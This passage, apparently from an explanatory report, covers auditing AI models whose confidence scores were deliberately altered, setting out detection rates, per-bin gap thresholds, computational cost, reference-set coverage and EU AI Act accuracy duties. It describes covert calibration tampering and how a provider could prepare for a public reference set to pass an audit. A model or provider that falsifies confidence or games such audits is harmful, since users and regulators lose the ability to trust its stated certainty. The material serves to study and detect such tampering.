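| Incomes | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |

The gap in the affected bin is a much clearer sign of alteration than the ECE, which averages over all cases. With a threshold of 10 points per bin, the audit would catch four of the five altered models and miss the one for incomes. A lower threshold would catch it but might also fail unaltered models, because small bins are noisy. At 65% accuracy, a 20-case bin has a standard error of 11 points.

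ECE on everyday images rose by almost 12 points, but changing the confidence on 1% of cases can raise it by at most 2. The retraining must also have disturbed the model's confidence on other cases, so the ECE on everyday images partly reflects this side effect.

The time needed for checking rises steeply with the size of the model. Checking 1,000 cases would take about 12 minutes for the income model but almost four days for the face model, with 1.27 terabytes of data exchanged. The researchers estimated the times for the two image models instead of running the full protocol. At these speeds, the method would be impractical for language models, which are far larger.

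#### What the reference set must contain

The audit can detect false uncertainty only in the kinds of cases the reference set contains. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected cases from the set, detection steadily weakened. If the reference set for a legal model contained no tax questions, the audit would not test the model's confidence on tax.

The auditor would have to check each domain separately, with enough cases in each. If the audit pooled the domains, the model in the law and geography example would pass with a gap of zero, even with every domain included.

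If the reference set is public, the provider could prepare for it. Questions the provider has never seen make the audit stronger but cost more to collect. A failed audit shows that the model needs a correction, but it doesn't prove tampering, since models can be miscalibrated without it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some public statements about accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must declare accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. According to the Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people.

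Article 15 does not mention calibration. The provider of the law and geography model could truthfully declare an accuracy of 80%. It might also have to disclose that accuracy is lower in law, if that counts as a foreseeable circumstance. But Article 15 does not explicitly require it to tell users that answers given with 80% confidence are right only 65% of the time in law. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and other performance metrics, which could eventually include calibration.

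These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

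Under the same regulation, the Commission's AI Office can order access to most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can appoint independent auditors for them. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an audit would not automatically lead to a published correction.

Providers must also register certain systems in an EU database, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. That database lists AI systems, but a register of corrections would need a separate entry for each model version and each domain.
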